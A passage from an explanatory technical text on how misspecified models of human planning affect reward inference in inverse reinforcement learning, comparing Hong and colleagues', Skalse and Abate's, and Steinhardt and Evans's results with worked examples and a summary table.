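E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the divergence between the agent's policy and the model's,

where the divergence is an average over the states the agent visits and assumes the true reward. The observer's model can therefore be wrong about rewards the agent doesn't have and places it never goes.

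The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. The log-likelihood then has a single peak and falls away from it ever more steeply.

With unlimited data, the bound takes only a few lines to prove. Write p for the agent's action probabilities and q(θ) for those the model gives under parameters θ. The observer chooses the θ̂ that minimises KL(p, q(θ)). Because of the curvature, the divergence at θ* is higher than at θ̂ by at least (c/2)‖θ* − θ̂‖². Since no divergence is negative,

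(c/2)‖θ* − θ̂‖² ≤ KL(p, q(θ*)) − KL(p, q(θ̂)) ≤ KL(p, q(θ*)).

Multiplying by 2/c gives the result.

The guarantee is weaker when c is smaller. Suppose walking past the doughnut shop is worth D = 2.1 more to the woman than stopping. With β = 1, the model predicts that she walks on 89 per cent of the time, but because of some quirk she does so only 84 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.012, and the observer infers that D is 1.66, an error of 0.44. The constant c is the smallest Fisher information of a choice over all the values of D that the observer considers. If these values range from −3 to 3, c is 0.045 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.72. If they range from −6 to 6, c is 0.0025 and the bound allows an error of up to 3.1, which is enough to reverse her preference.

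Log-concavity means roughly that if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. This is plausible for simple choices: someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. But Hong and colleagues found an exception on a grid of only nine squares. From the centre, the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, and going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent go up can explain the move by either a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the model can determine which fits better.

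The condition also excludes potential-based reward shaping, which never changes behaviour. If the parameters allow shaping, the log-probability is flat in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that a single reward fits best.

### Wrong dynamics, short-sightedness and crashed landers

Two corollaries apply the bound to particular biases. Suppose the agent is wrong about what its actions do, and let Δ be the largest total difference between its transition probabilities and the observer's for any action. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R_max in size, the divergence is at most

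2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

For an agent that discounts with γ while the observer assumes γ̂, it is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)].

Both limits shrink to zero in proportion to the error, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards up to 10, γ = 0.9 and γ̂ = 0.89, the second limit is 73. In the doughnut example, a divergence of 0.012 moved the estimate by 0.44.

The simulations are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small gridworlds, an agent could settle for a waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and its moves did not go as intended 30 per cent of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues gave the agent too much confidence in its moves, or too low a discount factor, and gradually increased the bias. The error in the inferred value stayed small as long as the divergence was small.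 The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did, since the same bias changed behaviour more in one gridworld than in the others.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from the flight. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft or had not finished learning to fly.

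For a test with human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human policy. The observer's model mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot. As the network's share rose, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

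This shows that a realistic set of mistakes need not cause disaster, but the test was gentle. The observer's model moved in a straight line towards the right answer, while a psychologist improving a model of people can't rely on such a direct path. All the experiments also had only one unknown number in the reward, which leaves little room for one part of the reward to compensate for an error in another.

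### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of the state, the action and the next state. They fix the environment, so a planner is a map from rewards to policies. The agent has true reward R* and uses planner g, so its policy is g(R*). The observer assumes the agent uses planner f. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*).

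In Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the inference counts as correct if R̂ and R* have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. This test cannot tell a slight error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance between rewards. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if:

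1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε;
2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between them is also at most ε;
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the central part of the definition. The second requires the observer to do well when its model is right, so that it can't pass the test just because two errors cancel. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

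The STARC distance between two rewards ignores differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. To calculate it, we take all the versions of one reward that differ only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. We pick the smallest version, scale it to length one, do the same for the other reward, and halve the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. Two rewards are close by this measure exactly when optimising one instead of the other can never lose much, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

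### What each planner tolerates

An observer who assumes the agent plans perfectly has no protection if that assumption is wrong in any way. Even when it is true, optimal behaviour is consistent with too many rewards, as explained in earlier sections.

Noisy planners do better, but the result depends on the kind of noise. Skalse and Abate use "Boltzmann-rational" only for Ramachandran and Amir's agent, which doesn't anticipate its own mistakes. If the observer assumes this planner, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the agent, whatever its planner, takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action with some nonzero probability. A woman who walks past the doughnuts 60 per cent of the time instead of 89 meets this requirement, but an impatient woman who usually stops doesn't. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about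 β, although the agent's true β may depend on its reward in any way.

Skalse and Abate's maximum-entropy model, the planner that solves the soft Bellman equation, also tolerates only a wrong β if the whole ranking has to be right. The previous section's warnings about a wrong β still apply, because they concern limited data and rewards of a fixed size.

Confusing these two noisy planners can be enough to reverse an inferred preference. Suppose the woman can eat at a diner worth 6 or enter a food hall with ten stalls worth 5 each. If she follows the soft Bellman equation with β = 1 and no discounting, the hall is worth 5 + log 10 ≈ 7.3 to her, and she enters it 79 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Ramachandran and Amir's planner concludes that each stall is worth 7.3, and therefore that she prefers the stalls to the diner.

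Skalse and Abate also prove that a planner can be robust to every sufficiently small change in the agent's policy only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous planner has this property, and both noisy planners are continuous. With β = 1, the woman walks on 52.5 per cent of the time if walking on is worth 0.1 more to her than stopping, and 47.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1 less. These two rewards have a STARC distance of 1 in this choice, but a quirk that changes her behaviour by five percentage points is enough to make the observer mistake one for the other.

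### Slightly wrong discounting and dynamics

An observer with the wrong discount factor γ can infer a reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the error in γ. Skalse and Abate prove this for any planner whose behaviour is unaffected by potential shaping, which includes all the usual ones with exponential discounting. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In 2022, they had expected that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but their later proof shows that this isn't guaranteed.

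Suppose the woman discounts with γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. The café, two blocks past the shop, is really worth 10. Her choices at the shop door fit a café worth 9.78, which is a harmless error. But they fit equally well a reward in which the café is worth 9.78 and she also loses 182 by walking on from the shop, then gains 200 at the next corner, whatever she does there. With γ = 0.91, the gain is worth 182 at the door and cancels the loss. An assistant that plans for her with this second reward and the correct γ of 0.9 values the gain at only 180. Walking on is then worth 7.92 for the café minus 2, or 5.92, so the assistant chooses the doughnuts, which are worth 6.

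The example also requires a strange reward. The distortion is the error in γ times the size of the cancelling reward, so with an error of 0.01, a street corner has to be worth 200 in a town where lunch is worth 10. An observer whose prior favours small rewards would pick the café worth 9.78. But a limit on the size of rewards isn't enough by itself, because the effect depends on how large the cancelling rewards are compared with the difference in value between the options. Much smaller ones would mislead an assistant about someone who barely cares where she eats.

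The same thing happens with transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same way under both. An observer who believes that the agent always moves where it intends cannot tell the two rewards apart from this behaviour, and the confusion matters because on a grid without slipping the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it. When the observer's probabilities are only slightly wrong, the harmful rewards must again be large, with outcomes that differ enormously in value but nearly balance on average.

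Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out this trick. Skalse and Abate give a more extreme restriction for the discount factor γ. If only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong γ does no harm, but only because γ then has no effect on which policy is best. In general, a restriction on the reward helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

### Whether the two groups disagree

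The theorems are compatible because they use different measures of error and allow different rewards. If an observer infers an advantage of −0.1 instead of 0.1 for the woman who is nearly indifferent, the squared error is 0.04. Hong and colleagues would count this mistake as tiny, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the worst possible. If the true advantage is 10 and the observer infers 20, the squared error is 100 and the STARC distance is 0.

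Hong and colleagues chose their measure because an assistant may use the reward in an environment nobody has seen yet, where a small disagreement could grow. STARC applies to one environment and one discount factor. It better indicates whether an assistant working in that environment would make choices that are bad by the person's own standards, but it gives a preference worth a tenth of a point the same weight as one worth a thousand points.

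The other difference is what the observer already knows about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and mostly don't examine when log-concavity holds. Both objections are fair. Strong log-concavity rules out the cancelling rewards that the negative results depend on, so the observer has to justify assuming it before relying on the bound. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when strong log-concavity fails could make a disastrous inference without knowing it.

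The negative results have a weakness too, because a single bad pair of rewards is enough to deny robustness. Skalse and Abate suggest requiring robustness only within some set of rewards, such as the simple ones, if the true reward very probably belongs to that set and the observer infers only rewards from it. Such a set seems realistic for route choice with a handful of known features, where improving the model of the traveller should usually improve the inferred reward. Nobody knows how to describe such a set when the reward must cover everything a person cares about.

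### Actions, information and plans the observer gets wrong

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) discusses errors that are harder to express as a wrong value of γ or β. The observer may not know what the agent did. In a video of two pilots, one hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels this blow as an action already treats it as evidence about his values. The observer may also be wrong about what the agent could have done, as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

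Mistakes about what the agent knows are at least as common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting will infer that they like resetting it. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want the side effects.

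Steinhardt and Evans simulated how one error in the model of the agent affects the inference as data arrive. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task with a disutility of 1, and she puts it off until the last day. An observer who assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise is very confident after six days that finishing the task is worth less than 1 to her, and would therefore give her bad advice on day seven. When she finally does it, the estimate returns roughly to where it began, because the observer now attributes the whole sequence to noise. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

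Long plans make a wrong model hard to notice. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. If this observer gives boring work a probability of 0.99 each day, the log-likelihood of the record is 99 log 0.99 + log 0.01 ≈ −5.6. An observer who understands the goal but is vague about the details, and gives each day's action a probability of 0.94, scores 100 log 0.94 ≈ −6.2. The first observer scores higher despite being wrong about the reward, and will keep predicting boring work even when a shortcut to the goal appears. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the few predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100 here, and focusing on getting those right.

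They add that the records people can most easily collect are often the wrong kind for inferring plans. Websites have short records of huge numbers of people, but plans show up in long records of one person. If a politician gains two points in polls that ask different people each time, two per cent of voters may have switched to her, or six per cent may have switched to her and four per cent away. Likewise, records of one afternoon from each of a thousand people may not show who is working towards a goal and who is enjoying the work.

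### Noticing the error, or allowing for it

An observer can detect a wrong planner from more trajectories only if they contain behaviour that no permitted reward can explain under that planner. In a single environment with an unrestricted reward, this may never happen. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits their Boltzmann model perfectly under some reward. In the town with 100 corners, for instance, the observer can choose 400 rewards to match 300 independent probabilities.

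A second town with different streets but the same rewards adds 300 probabilities. If the two towns together determine the reward up to a constant, the observer must match 600 probabilities with 399 unknowns, and a wrong planner will usually fail to match some of them. Describing the reward with three feature weights has a similar effect, since even one town then provides far more probabilities than unknowns. But the observer can't tell from a misfit whether the planner or the choice of features is wrong.

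Small misfits also take many observations to detect. In the earlier example, the woman walked on 84 per cent of the time instead of 89. Even an observer who already knew the rewards, and was comparing the model with the correct figure of 84 per cent, would need about 250 visits to reach average odds of 20 to 1 against the model.

An observer who can't find the error can still allow for it. For cases where the observer has the dynamics wrong, Skalse and Abate point to an algorithm that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 for agents and observers with different transition probabilities. A simple version of the idea is to keep a range of possible dynamics and act only on conclusions that hold for all of them. Suppose the observer infers from the woman's choices that a short cut with a sometimes locked gate is worth 8 to her on average, against 6 for the safe route, and that finding the gate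 locked is worth 0. If the observer knows only that she puts the chance of an open gate between 0.4 and 0.9, getting through is worth between 8.9 and 20. The observer can safely conclude that she prefers getting through to taking the safe route, but not that she would still prefer it if getting through required a detour that reduced its worth to her by 5.

This protects the observer only if the range contains the truth, and a wide range may leave few conclusions to act on. The observer can instead learn the agent's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, as described earlier. Skalse and Abate also recommend combining behaviour with other sources of evidence, and planning for the possibility that the inferred reward is wrong.

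The table compares five assumptions. The second column applies when the reward has a few parameters and the model is strongly log-concave in them. The third column applies when any reward is possible.

| Assumption that is wrong | Few parameters, log-concave model | Any reward possible | Would more trajectories expose the error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting | Squared error at most proportional to the error in γ | No guarantee, however small the error | Repeats would not; choices at several delays or in other environments can |
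| Dynamics | Squared error at most proportional to the error in the transition probabilities | No guarantee, however small the error | Repeats would not; environments in which the same move has different consequences can |
| Beliefs | As for dynamics if the agent misjudges what its actions do; otherwise only the general 2/c bound | No guarantee | Only if the records include choices made after the agent learns the truth, or with different beliefs |
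| Noise | The general 2/c bound | A wrong β keeps the ranking of policies; under Ramachandran and Amir's planner, other noise keeps the best policy if the best action is still the most frequent | A wrong β never shows unless some reward difference is known; other errors can show in varied environments |
| Planning horizon | The general 2/c bound | No guarantee if the agent's short horizon makes a worse action the most frequent | Repeats would not; starting points at different distances from the goal can |
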